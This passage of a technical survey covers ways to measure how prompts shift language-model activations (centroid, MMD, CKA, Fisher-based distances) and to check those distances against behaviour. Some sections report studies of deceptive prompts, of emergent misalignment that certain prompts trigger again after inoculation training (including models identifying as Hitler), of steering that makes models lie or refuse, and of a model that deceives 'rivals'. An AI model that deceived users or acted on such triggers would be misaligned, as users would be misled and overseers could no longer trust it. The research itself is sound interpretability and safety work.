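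The noise floor is high for spans of 100 tokens. The average Wasserstein distance was about 0.67 in the first quarter of the positions, where the attempts should still be similar, and only 0.75 in the last quarter. This noise is tolerable because nearly all the spans have the same size and only their relative distances matter.

Position in the text explains much of the correlation between the distance and the model's chance of completing the problem correctly from a given point. After averaging by position, the rank correlation was −0.96. Among spans at similar positions, it was much weaker, ranging from −0.055 near the start to −0.225 later on.

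### A prediction task in which cosine distance did best

Madan and colleagues found the opposite ranking, using activations from image networks. They trained linear models to predict the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex from those activations, then tested the models on images unlike the training images. For example, they held out the quarter of images with the highest contrast. They made 15 such splits in each of 109 recording sessions and compared how well different distances between the training and test images predicted the models' accuracy.

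The average cosine distance from each test image to its closest training image did best, ahead of MMD and a measure based on how accurately a classifier could distinguish training images from test images. Its rank correlation was the −0.45 given earlier, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in the ranks. On other splits the correlation was −0.49, but the team had built those splits by sorting the images by cosine distance, which gave this measure an advantage.

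Cosine distance probably did well here because the team used it to measure how far an image was from the closest training image, and a linear model tends to fail on an image when it has seen nothing similar. MMD and the classifier measure whether two distributions differ as a whole, and the classifier's accuracy stops rising once it reaches 100%. In the training experiment, by contrast, the cosine distance was between averages, which don't show how individual vectors vary.

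The character-identification experiment by Sun, Lu and colleagues also suggests that the distance formula may matter less than how the activations are processed beforehand. Replacing cosine with Euclidean distance in their nearest-neighbour method gave a similar AUROC, while projecting the activations onto learned directions raised it considerably.

A comparison of metrics should change one thing at a time. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested whether training image networks on normal labels increased the separation between classes. Its own measure showed a consistent increase, while three alternatives, including energy distance, did not. But the paper's measure combined weights with activations, while energy distance used activations alone, so their disagreement could come from either the distance or the vectors.

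### Setting a ground truth

Agreement between two distances doesn't show that either is right. Researchers who study similarity measures such as CKA have dealt with this by building cases in which they know the correct answer. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, argued that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. Their procedure was:

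1. Collect many sets of activations that differ in some known way, such as the layer or the random seed used in training.
2. Choose a task and measure how accurately each set supports it. Take the best set as the reference.
3. For every other set, calculate its distance from the reference and its difference in accuracy.
4. Report the rank correlation between the two.

They compared CKA with two other measures. Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one matrix to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. PWCCA looks for pairs of directions, one in each matrix, whose values are highly correlated. These are some of the rank correlations for BERT, an older language model:

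| What varied | Accuracy used as ground truth | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and seed | Probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and number of principal components deleted | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Seed for the final stage of training | Model's answers on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seeds for both stages of training | Model's answers on a test with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

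No measure did best on every task, and all of them failed on the last one. In BERT's last layer, Ding and colleagues had to delete 97% of the principal components, starting with the smallest, before CKA showed a bigger change than a new random seed would cause. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). CKA depends so heavily on the directions with the most variance that the others barely affect it, which is also a common problem with cosine similarity.

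*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) extended this to 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets covering text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests use differences in the models' predictions as the ground truth, and the other four rely on how the researchers built the models. For example, they trained five models on correct labels and five on random labels. A good measure should give higher similarity to pairs of models within a group than to pairs from different groups.

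Again, no measure was best throughout. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Preprocessing also affected the results. Two of the measures are Procrustes distances that differ only in whether they first scale each matrix to the same overall size. At telling BERT models apart by how many of their training labels were random, the unscaled version scored 0.86 and the scaled version 0.49, where 1 is perfect. When the models differed in how much the team had altered their training texts, scaling helped slightly (0.52 against 0.43).

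These rankings don't tell us which distance to use between two prompt conditions. Both benchmarks compare different models or layers on the same inputs, and most of the leading measures remove any movement of the average before they start. The idea of constructing a known difference does carry over, and it is cheap to apply to prompts:

1. Split the questions at random into two halves and collect activations for both under the neutral prompt.
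2. In one half, replace a randomly chosen fraction p of the activations with those for the same questions under the deceptive prompt.
3. Calculate each candidate distance between the halves.
4. Repeat with new random splits and with p = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

When a fraction p of one prompt's activations is replaced with the other's, the population values of the centroid distance, the MMD and the Wasserstein distance should each be p times their values for the full prompt change. Squared MMD should be p² times its full value, so replacing 10% of the activations produces 1% of the full squared MMD. The result at p = 0 is the noise floor. The most sensitive distance is the one that reliably exceeds its floor at the smallest p. A researcher who chooses a metric this way should use different questions for the final measurement.

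### When the choice matters

If a prompt adds nearly the same vector v to every activation, most distances agree. The distance between centroids and the Wasserstein distance both equal the length of v, the Fréchet distance equals the square of that length, and for small shifts a Gaussian MMD is roughly proportional to the length. The distance between centroids is the best choice in this case because it is simple and has a low noise floor.

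Mahalanobis distance and probes can give a different ranking even in this case. Suppose one prompt moves the activations by 2 units in a direction where their standard deviation is 4, and another moves them by 1 unit in a direction where it is 0.1. The first prompt has twice the effect by Euclidean distance. The Mahalanobis distances are 0.5 and 10, so the second prompt has 20 times the effect by that metric. Cosine distance can also rank the prompts differently, because it ignores vector length.

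The choice of metric matters most when the sets are small, and when a prompt changes the spread or grouping of the activations without moving their mean much. A simple check is to calculate both the distance between the sets' means and a distance between whole distributions, such as MMD. If the two rank the prompts differently, subtracting each set's mean and recalculating the MMD shows how much of the difference between the sets remains.

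The table below matches common questions to a metric. The sample sizes are rough guides for activations with a few thousand coordinates.

| Question | Pairing and sample size | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| How far did the average activation move? | Paired, about 50 questions or more | Euclidean distance between centroids, divided by the typical length of a neutral activation |
| How far did the average activation move? | Unpaired, a few hundred per set | The same, after subtracting the noise floor from the squared distance |
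| Did the average direction change, whatever the length? | Paired or unpaired, sizes as above | Cosine distance between centroids, centred on a third set of prompts, with the ratio of their lengths |
| Do the distributions differ in any way? | Paired, a few hundred questions | MMD without the matched terms k(aᵢ, bᵢ), at several bandwidths, with labels swapped within questions |
| Do the distributions differ in any way? | Unpaired, a few hundred per set | Unbiased MMD or energy distance, with an ordinary permutation test |
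| Did the spread or grouping change? | Either, about 800 per set or more | MMD with a bandwidth well below the median, after subtracting each set's own mean |
| How far apart are two clearly separate sets? | Unpaired, a few hundred per set | Energy distance |
| How far apart are two very large sets? | Unpaired, many thousands of activations | Sliced Wasserstein distance |
| Is the shift large compared with natural variation? | Either, several hundred neutral activations | Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage |
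| Could a monitor recognise the prompt from one activation? | Either, several hundred questions, with pairs kept together when splitting the data | AUROC of a linear probe, with the gap in standard deviations |
| Does a reference set contain anything like this input? | One activation against a large reference set | Distance to the nearest vector |
| Do two models arrange the same questions alike? | Paired, as many questions as possible | CKA together with Procrustes distance |

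## Checking a distance against what the model does

A distance between sets of activations can be large, precisely estimated and statistically significant even if the difference has no effect on what the model writes. A predictive check uses inputs that were not used to calculate the distance, and tests whether prompts with larger distances also produce larger changes in behaviour. A causal check changes the activations while the model runs and tests whether its answers change.

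### Why a large distance may have no effect

Later layers respond to some directions much more than to others. Suppose activations have two coordinates and the model answers "yes" whenever the second is positive. Moving an activation from (3, 1) to (9, 1) covers 6 units and doesn't change the answer, but moving it from (3, 1) to (3, −1) covers only 2 units and reverses it.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a possible case of this in the small model Gemma 3 4B. People tend to gamble differently after a loss they have settled than after one that is still open. Walsh and Barkett wrote matched pairs of prompts describing settled and open outcomes, and computed the vector between the centroids of the two sets of activations at layer 18. In 91% of 756 new pairs, the settled version lay further along this vector than the open one.

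But the separation hardly predicted what the model did. Within matched pairs, the size of the shift correlated at 0.072 with the change in the model's wager and at 0.001 with the change in its appetite for risk. Without matching, the link would have looked strong, because across all the prompts a shift of one standard deviation went with a wager 84 francs higher. That difference fell to 5 francs after controlling for the subject of the prompt, the kind of outcome and the amount of money.

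Adding the vector to the activations didn't reliably change the wagers either. The median change was zero at every strength, and pushing in either direction raised the average slightly. But the same kind of intervention had little effect even when the model only had to classify an outcome as settled or open, and the proportion of "settled" answers rose only from 14% to 20%. The intervention may have been too weak, or in the wrong place, to show whether the model uses this information.

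### Stable regions

Even along a direction that matters, the effect may not be proportional to the distance. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, demonstrated this by moving gradually from one prompt's activation to another's. They took the activations A and B at the last token after the first layer, and replaced A with

A + α(B − A)

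for 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. For each value, they measured how far the activation after the last layer had moved from its original position.

Every step covers the same Euclidean distance. Yet for prompts with different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then levelled off. For sentences that differed only in "mist" and "dust", the output changed almost steadily. Janiak and colleagues concluded that activation space contains stable regions separated by narrow boundaries, and that the output changes little within each region.

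They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated book extracts, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while untrained models gave nearly straight lines. They had seen similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) notes that these flat stretches become more pronounced when more layers separate the change from the measurement. A small distance in an early layer may therefore be a poorer guide to the output than the same relative distance in a late one.

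*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice et al., 2026) found that a ridge of rapid change usually separates two real activations. Artificial activations with matching statistics mostly had no such ridge between them. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals and compliant answers occupied different regions, and moving the activation at a single token into the refusal region made the model refuse a harmless request. When the researchers adjusted the steering strength for each input so that the activation landed in the region for Chinese, the model produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens than with a fixed strength. Whether a prompt's shift crosses a boundary may therefore matter more than how large the shift is.

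### Predicting behaviour after inoculation prompting

The study by Kwon and colleagues is a good example of a predictive check. It concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of harmful data, such as bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers on other subjects. Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent this. During training, developers add an instruction that explicitly asks for the bad behaviour, and they leave it out when they use the model. One hypothesis is that the instruction makes the harmful data less surprising, so the model learns to behave badly only when it receives that instruction.

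The protection is incomplete because other prompts can bring the behaviour back, and we can't reliably tell which ones from their wording. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that identified as Hitler in 90% of cases under the inoculation prompt, which asked for answers that a well-known 20th-century person might have given. Paraphrases with the same meaning also triggered this, but removing only "well-known" or only "20th-century" stopped it.

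Kwon and colleagues tested whether activations predict the triggers better. They trained a 7-billion-parameter and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each of five kinds of harmful advice, always under the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. They then tried 18 system prompts, including the training prompt, an empty one, "You give bad advice" and "You write secure code".

To measure behaviour, they asked eight open questions 50 times under each prompt, and another language model judged the answers. To measure activations, they used a separate list of questions, so no question could affect both the predictor and the behaviour it was meant to predict. They recorded h(q, t), the activation at the last token of the input for question q under system prompt t, and calculated two predictors:

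- **Similarity to the training average:** the average over questions of cos(h(q, t), μ), where μ is the mean activation over all the training examples with their inoculation prompt.
- **Similarity on the same question:** the average over questions of cos(h(q, t), h(q, p)), where p is the inoculation prompt.

The second predictor uses paired activations, which removes some of the variation due to question content. For comparison, the team converted each system prompt into a vector with a separate text encoder and calculated its cosine similarity to the inoculation prompt's vector.

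They also tested a harmless behaviour by training models to answer maths problems in a foreign language and in capital letters, under the prompt "You always capitalize your responses." They measured how often 20 system prompts made the models answer in capitals again on 400 new questions. The table gives rank correlations with the behaviour, averaged over the training datasets.

| Behaviour | Model | Layer used | Similarity to the training average | Similarity of the prompt texts |
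|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 7B | 16 of 28 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers | 14B | 32 of 48 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7B | 27 of 28 | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14B | 47 of 48 | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The text encoder probably failed on capitals because prompts such as "Do not write in uppercase" are about the same subject as the inoculation prompt but ask for the opposite. "Write like a royal herald" has little in common with the inoculation prompt but may well produce capitals.

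The results for capitals are less impressive than they look because they come from layers at or next to the end of the model, where the activation largely determines the next token. A model about to write a capital letter should have a similar activation there whatever the prompt was, so the predictor partly measures the behaviour it is meant to predict. The results for misaligned answers come from layers half to two-thirds of the way through the model, so this explanation is less likely to apply to them.

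### How far the correlations can be trusted

Kwon and colleagues chose the layer where similarity to the training average had the highest rank correlation with behaviour. According to a caption, the correlations in this search came from held-out prompts, but the appendix lists only one set of prompts for each behaviour. If the search and the final results used the same prompts, the correlations are somewhat too high, and the text encoder had no similar advantage. The same-question predictor showed a similar pattern, which is reassuring because the team hadn't chosen the layer to suit it.

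The inoculation prompt was also one of the test prompts. It is perfectly similar to itself and a very strong trigger, which raises every correlation. If it ranked first on both similarity and behaviour, removing it would lower the correlation for activations from 0.89 to about 0.87 and the correlation for text from 0.67 to about 0.61, so including it doesn't explain the advantage of activations over text.

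The small number of prompts is a bigger limitation. With 18 prompts, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 0.7 to 0.96 for a rank correlation of 0.89, and about 0.3 to 0.87 for a correlation of 0.67. Averaging over five datasets doesn't remove this uncertainty, because all five used the same prompts. Results could also differ if the models were trained again. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which tested a related method, found that the effect of negating the inoculation prompt varied widely between training runs.

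Even a precise correlation would not show that the similarity between activations causes the harmful answers. The prompt "You give bad advice" might produce harmful answers even in a model without harmful training, and might separately produce an activation similar to the malicious prompt's. Subtracting the original model's rate of harmful answers under each prompt would partly address this. A more direct test would move the activations under a harmless prompt towards the training average. If the similarity matters, this should make misaligned answers more common than a move of the same length in a random direction would.

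Despite these limits, the design is easy to copy. In the experiment on deceptive prompts proposed earlier, a researcher could measure each wording's distance from the neutral centroid on half the statements and the model's accuracy under that wording on the other half. A correlation over all the wordings might show only that deceptive prompts differ from irrelevant ones in both distance and accuracy, so the researcher should also calculate it within the deceptive condition. With nine deceptive wordings, a rank correlation must reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 0.05 level, so more wordings would help.

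Another possible predictor, besides distance from a reference point, is a projection onto a single direction. *Neural Transparency* (2025) predicts how strongly a chatbot will show a trait by projecting the activation at the last token of its system prompt onto a vector for that trait. The projection ignores movement in every other direction, which helps when the researcher already knows which behaviour to look for.

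### Swapping activations between prompts

The simplest causal check is activation patching, which means running the model under one prompt with some of its activations replaced by those recorded under another. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) combined patching with a predictive check. They used CKA over the tokens of each question to compare activations with and without each of 20 system prompts in 17 models. In models where CKA fell below 0.95 in more of the layers, answers also varied more between prompts (rank correlation 0.76).

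They then ran the models on ten coding questions with a system prompt, but replaced the activations in five layers with those from a run without one. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing the five layers with the lowest CKA changed the amount of code in the answers more than replacing the five with the highest. This supports the idea that the prompt acts through the layers it changes most. However, substituting more dissimilar activations also disturbs the model more. A control with random changes of the same size would show how much of the result comes from that disturbance.

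Usama and Chang also found that prompts assigning a character lowered CKA below 0.95 in about 50% of layers in their 14 smaller models, compared with 7% for safety prompts. They conclude that the models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply. But CKA ignores any shift in activations that is the same for every token, and a safety prompt could act through such a shift. A classifier trained on the differences between activations with and without a prompt identified the type of prompt with 97.8% accuracy, so the prompts changed the activations in ways that CKA did not detect. The questions were also general, so there was little reason for the models to refuse.

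### Splitting the change into simpler movements

Cheng and Kriegeskorte's study, also described at the start, goes further by testing which part of a prompt's effect on the activations changes the answers. An example shows why this matters. Suppose four stories have these activations when the model is asked about their emotion or their topic:

| Story | Emotion prompt | Topic prompt |
|---|---|---|
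| Happy, about work | (1, 3) | (13, 1) |
| Happy, about travel | (−1, 3) | (7, 1) |
| Sad, about work | (1, −3) | (13, −1) |
| Sad, about travel | (−1, −3) | (7, −1) |

The two happy stories are close together under the emotion prompt, and the two stories about work are close together under the topic prompt. The squared distances between each story's activations under the two prompts add up to 432. Adding (10, 0) to every activation under the emotion prompt reduces this total to 32, so one shared shift accounts for 400/432, or 93%, of it. The shifted stories are still grouped by emotion, so the change in grouping is entirely in the remaining 7%.

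Cheng and Kriegeskorte applied this calculation to three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and three models that also take images (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B). Each of their six datasets contained 1,000 to 1,920 texts or images. The maps they fitted between prompts were of five kinds:

| Map | Formula | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | x + b | Moves every activation by the same vector |
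| Rotation with uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | Turns or reflects the whole set and changes its size |
| Axis-wise scaling | b + (x − a)QD | Stretches each axis by a different amount after the rotation |
| Affine | b + (x − a)M | Mixes and stretches directions in any linear way |
| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | Bends the space, using a small neural network g |

For each map f, they calculated the share of the change that it explained:

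R² = 1 − ‖B − f(A)‖² / ‖B − A‖²

They fitted each map on four-fifths of the inputs and calculated R² on the rest, repeating this until each fifth had been held out once. This cross-validation is essential because M has about 17 million entries at a width of 4,096, far more than the number of inputs. The gain in R² from one map to the next measures what each extra kind of movement contributes.

Translation explained the most, especially in early layers. Moving to an affine map added the next largest share, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Axis-wise scaling and the nonlinear map each added little. This order held for all six kinds of prompt pair, but the shares varied between models. Translation explained less in the early layers of OPT-2.7B than in those of Llama and Qwen.

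The maps also depended partly on the texts used to fit them. In Llama, maps fitted on emotional stories worked less well on passages in different writing styles, mainly because the shared shift explained less in deeper layers. A steering vector that reproduces a prompt's effect on one dataset may therefore need checking on another.

For the causal check, the team ran a model on new inputs under prompt A, replaced the last token's activation at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model continue. They also substituted the real activation from prompt B to get an upper limit. In both cases, the model could still attend to the earlier tokens of prompt A.

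In one example, LLaVA-OneVision received a photograph and the question "What is 2+2?", while prompt B asked how many people were in the image. These are its answers for five photographs after a change at layer 22:

| Activation used | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Photo 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Translation | two | two | two | two | 4 |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | two | zero | 0 | five | 4 |
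| Affine | two | 0 | 0 | five | 4 |
| Real activation from prompt B | two | 0 | 0 | five | 4 |

In most cases, the shared shift stopped the model from answering the sum, but the model usually said "two" whatever the photograph showed. Rotating the set as well was enough to give the right count. Qwen3-VL required a different change. When that model had been asked whether there were people in the image, the shared shift left it answering "yes", and the affine map more consistently made it give a number.

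These are selected examples, but the overall scores followed the same pattern. Translation alone changed behaviour substantially, and the nonlinear map was not much better than the affine one.

A single distance would not have shown any of this. The squared distance between two prompts is mostly translation, so two prompts can be equally far from a neutral one even if only one of them regroups the inputs. The largest distances in the study came from pairs whose first prompt, such as "What is the capital of France?", was unrelated to the text or image, so a large distance may just mean that the model is doing a different task.

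### When a causal check fails

If changing the activations has no effect, the intervention itself may be at fault. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) included a planned test for this. It steered activations towards a different answer at the point where the model gives its answer, which is where steering should have worked if it worked anywhere. The answer changed in none of 400 cases, so the paper treats its steering results as uninterpretable, not as evidence that the activations don't matter. Substituting activations from other places in the text was more informative. A random change of the same size had an effect in only 0.3% of cases, so the effect of the substitution depended on what the activations represented.

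Another possibility is that the behaviour can't move in the expected direction. In one experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear classifier read the truth perfectly from a model's activations, but the model never told the truth to a "rival" in 1,000 trials at each steering strength. That rules out an increase of more than about 0.3 percentage points at the strengths tested. The model also never told rivals the truth without steering, so the experiment couldn't have detected a decrease.

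*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) points out that different internal changes can produce the same behaviour. Even if adding a vector is enough to make a model lie, a deceptive prompt may work in another way. Subtracting the vector under the deceptive prompt tests this more directly. If the model becomes honest again, while random changes of the same size leave it deceptive, the prompt probably acts through the vector's direction.

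### Distances defined by their effect on the output

Instead of calculating a distance and then checking it, a researcher can build the effect on the output into the distance. Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Geometry*, did this for small changes in a prompt's wording. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If token v has probability p_v and a small change δ raises its logit by ℓ_v, the squared length of δ is

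‖δ‖² = Σ p_v (ℓ_v − ℓ̄)²,

where ℓ̄ is the average of the ℓ_v, weighted by the probabilities. Subtracting ℓ̄ matters because raising every logit equally doesn't change the probabilities. This is the Fisher information metric. Half of ‖δ‖² is approximately the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new probabilities, a standard measure of how much a distribution has changed.

Suppose there are two possible tokens, and a change raises one logit by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1. If both tokens start with a probability of 0.5, the squared length of the change is 0.01. If they start at 0.99 and 0.01, it is only about 0.0004, because the same change hardly affects a confident prediction.

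The formula applies to small changes, but replacing a word is a large one, so Cavanagh and colleagues tried three ways of applying it. They calculated the length at the original prompt, averaged it over both prompts, and added up the lengths of many small steps along the straight line between the prompts' input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. They took 200 messages to a bank's chatbot, made 50 versions of each by replacing one token, and compared every distance with the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities. The table gives the average rank correlation within each message's versions.

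| Distance | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2-small |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, between input embeddings | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Cosine, between input embeddings | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Output-based, at one prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Output-based, average of both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Output-based, along the line | 0.84 | 0.91 |

In one message, replacing "you" with the French "Vous" made Qwen3 reply in French, the largest change among the 50 versions. The output-based distance along the line ranked this replacement second, while Euclidean distance ranked it 32nd.

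The comparison favours the output-based distances in several ways. The replacement words were close neighbours of the originals, so the Euclidean distances were all similar and unlikely to rank the versions well. The output-based distance along the line also adds up the same changes in probability that the KL divergence measures. The baselines used input embeddings, which the model had not yet processed, so the results don't show that distances between activations in later layers are equally poor.

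The best version isn't a practical shortcut either because, as Cavanagh and colleagues note, it requires running the model on the edited prompt, and one ordinary pass on that prompt gives the KL divergence directly. Only the version calculated at the original prompt can predict the effect of an edit without running it. When they restricted the test to comparisons between an original message and its edits, this version had a correlation of 0.35 in GPT-2, compared with 0.06 for Euclidean distance. In Qwen3, it was no better than Euclidean distance (0.22 and 0.21).

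The steps along the line also support the finding of stable regions. In GPT-2, the same small step typically changed the output about four times as much near the middle of the line as at either end, and in Qwen3 about 1.6 times as much. The output is most sensitive between two real prompts, as the jumps Janiak and colleagues saw would suggest.

*FishBack* (2026) applies the same idea to activations instead of input embeddings. According to Cavanagh and colleagues, it found that only a few percent of the available dimensions in GPT-2 have much influence on the next token. A prompt could therefore move an activation in most directions with little immediate effect.

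For two system prompts, the simplest output-based measure is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities for each question, averaged over the questions. It needs no extra forward passes, because the runs that provide the activations also provide the probabilities. If the activation distance is large and this divergence is close to zero, switching prompts barely affects the first token of the answer. It may still change later tokens, so the researcher should also compare complete answers.

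## How width and depth change the numbers

Suppose a deceptive prompt moves the centroid by a squared distance of 20 in a small model and 170 in a large one. Much of that gap may come from the large model's greater width rather than a stronger effect of the prompt. This section mostly compares the widths of the smallest GPT-2 (768, with 12 layers) and Llama-3-70B (8,192, with 80 layers). The calculations begin by assuming that activations vary equally and independently in every coordinate, which is not true of real activations.

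### Cosines between random directions

If two vectors point in random directions in d dimensions, their cosine averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. Rotating the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis doesn't change the cosine, which is then the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d.

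The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.036 at a width of 768 and 0.011 at 8,192. A cosine of 0.1 between the shifts caused by two prompts is therefore 2.8 standard deviations from zero at the smaller width and 9 at the larger. Among 1,000 pairs of random directions, about six would have a cosine of at least 0.1 in absolute value at the smaller width, and almost certainly none would at the larger.

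This baseline doesn't apply to raw activations, which share an offset. In the speech models that Godey and colleagues tested, the average cosine between unrelated activations was at least 0.2 in every layer. They cite earlier work in which subtracting the mean made the activations of text models point almost equally in all directions. The baseline therefore suits centred activations and difference vectors better, though these can also point in some directions more than others.

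### The noise in a centroid distance

With a variance of 1 per coordinate and 100 unpaired inputs per set, the noise floor of the squared distance between centroids is 2d/100, where d is the width. This is about 15 at a width of 768 and 164 at 8,192. Subtracting the floor from the distances of 20 and 170 above would leave about 5 and 6.

Subtracting the floor removes the bias but not the noise. If the prompts have no effect, the squared distance has a standard deviation of √(8d)/n, which is 0.78 in the small model and 2.56 in the large one. This standard deviation grows with width, so a shift of fixed length is harder to detect in a wider model.

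*Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* works out how much harder. For small shifts, the power of a test on the unbiased centroid distance is approximately

Φ(n‖Δ‖² / √(8 Tr(Σ²)) − z),

where Δ is the shift between the population means, Σ is the covariance matrix and z is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. With equal, independent coordinates of variance 1, Tr(Σ²) is simply d. A shift of two standard deviations, tested with 100 inputs per set, would then be detected over 99% of the time at a width of 768 and 47% of the time at 8,192. To keep the power constant for small shifts, n has to grow with √d, so 100 inputs in the small model correspond to about 330 in the large one.

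The paper proves that a Gaussian MMD with a wide bandwidth has the same power against a shift in the mean. The linear-time MMD estimate, which uses each vector only once, does worse. According to *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing*, the number of inputs it needs grows in proportion to the width when the shift is small, so 100 inputs at the smaller width would correspond to about 1,070 at the larger one.

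### Why squared MMD shrinks

Reddi and colleagues calculated how MMD depends on width. Suppose both sets come from Gaussians with variance σ² in every coordinate, and their means differ by Δ. The difference x − y between an activation from each set is then Gaussian with mean Δ and variance 2σ² per coordinate. Averaging the Gaussian kernel over this distribution gives

E k(x, y) = (1 + 2σ²/h²)^(−d/2) · exp(−‖Δ‖² / (2(h² + 2σ²))).

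For two activations from the same set, Δ is 0 and the second factor is 1. Inserting these averages into the formula for squared MMD gives

MMD² = 2(1 + 2σ²/h²)^(−d/2) · [1 − exp(−‖Δ‖² / (2(h² + 2σ²)))].

When the shift is small, 1 − exp(−t) is close to t, so

MMD² ≈ (1 + 2σ²/h²)^(−d/2) · ‖Δ‖² / (h² + 2σ²).

Now set h = σ√d, which is the narrower version of the median heuristic. The first factor becomes (1 + 2/d)^(−d/2), which is close to 1/e, and the denominator becomes σ²(d + 2). The result is

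MMD² ≈ ‖Δ‖² / (σ²(d + 2)e).

For a shift of one standard deviation in total, this is 1/((d + 2)e). The table compares it with the noise in the unbiased estimate for 100 inputs per set.

| | d = 768 | d = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| True squared MMD | 0.00048 | 0.000045 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate if there is no shift | 0.00038 | 0.00012 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.3 | 0.4 |

From the small model to the large one, the squared MMD falls by a factor of nearly 11, but its ratio to the noise falls only by a factor of about 3 because the noise falls too. Most of the fall in squared MMD is a change of scale, since h² grows with the width and the same shift is a smaller fraction of it. The biased estimate hides this fall completely because its noise floor is about 0.013 at both widths, which is 26 times the true value in the small model and 280 times in the large one.

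The usual error bound for MMD doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, which gave MMD a reputation for working well in high-dimensional spaces. Reddi and colleagues point out that this bound concerns how accurately one can estimate the MMD, and doesn't guarantee that one can distinguish it from zero when the true value is shrinking.

As width grows, the squared MMD shrinks faster for a difference in spread than for a shift of the mean. If a prompt doubles the standard deviation along one direction and changes nothing else, the squared MMD is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the width, and falls from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁸.

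Using one fixed bandwidth for both models is even worse. With h = 10σ, the one-standard-deviation shift gives a squared MMD of about 0.000005 at a width of 768 and less than 10⁻³⁷ at 8,192. Nearly all the kernel values in the larger model are close to zero, so the estimate contains almost no information about the prompt.

### What counts as the same difference

These calculations keep the length of the shift fixed while the width grows. Shifting every coordinate by one standard deviation instead gives the opposite result.

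| | d = 768 | d = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared MMD, shift (1, 0, …, 0) | 0.00048 | 0.000045 |
| Squared MMD, shift (1, 1, …, 1) | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| KL divergence, shift (1, 0, …, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| KL divergence, shift (1, 1, …, 1) | 384 | 4,096 |

The second shift is longer, with a length of √d that grows with the width. The squared MMD stays the same while its noise shrinks, so the difference is easier to detect in the wider model. Spreading the shift over many coordinates doesn't matter, because rotating the space could put the whole shift along a single axis.

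Reddi and colleagues noted that earlier simulations had shifted the mean in two different ways without justifying either. Gretton and colleagues had shifted every coordinate and found that power hardly depended on the dimension, while a later paper shifted a single coordinate and found that power fell quickly. Reddi and colleagues proposed holding the KL divergence constant to make comparisons fair, because it limits how well any test can distinguish two distributions. For these Gaussians it equals ‖Δ‖²/(2σ²), so only the single-coordinate shift keeps it constant as the dimension grows.

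Their definition suits a comparison of tests, but it doesn't establish what a prompt does in a larger model. The first shift is the better description if the prompt changes one feature by a fixed number of standard deviations, and the second is better if the prompt moves activations by a fixed percentage of their length. A researcher who writes that two models respond "equally strongly" therefore has to state which quantity is equal.

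### With few inputs, MMD sees mostly the mean and the total variance

In a wide space with independent coordinates, the distances between activations are nearly equal. If each coordinate has unit variance, the squared distance between two activations from one set averages 2d, where d is the width. The standard deviation of the squared distance is 5% of that average at a width of 768 and 1.6% at 8,192.

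Write V_A and V_B for the total variances of the two sets. Squared distances within A are then all close to 2V_A, those within B are close to 2V_B, and those between the sets are close to V_A + V_B + ‖Δ‖². If f(t) = exp(−t/(2h²)) is the Gaussian kernel as a function of squared distance, the squared MMD is roughly

f(2V_A) + f(2V_B) − 2f(V_A + V_B + ‖Δ‖²).

This is zero whenever the sets have the same mean and total variance, even if they differ in other ways. Information about those other differences is in the small deviations of the distances from their averages, which take many more samples to measure.

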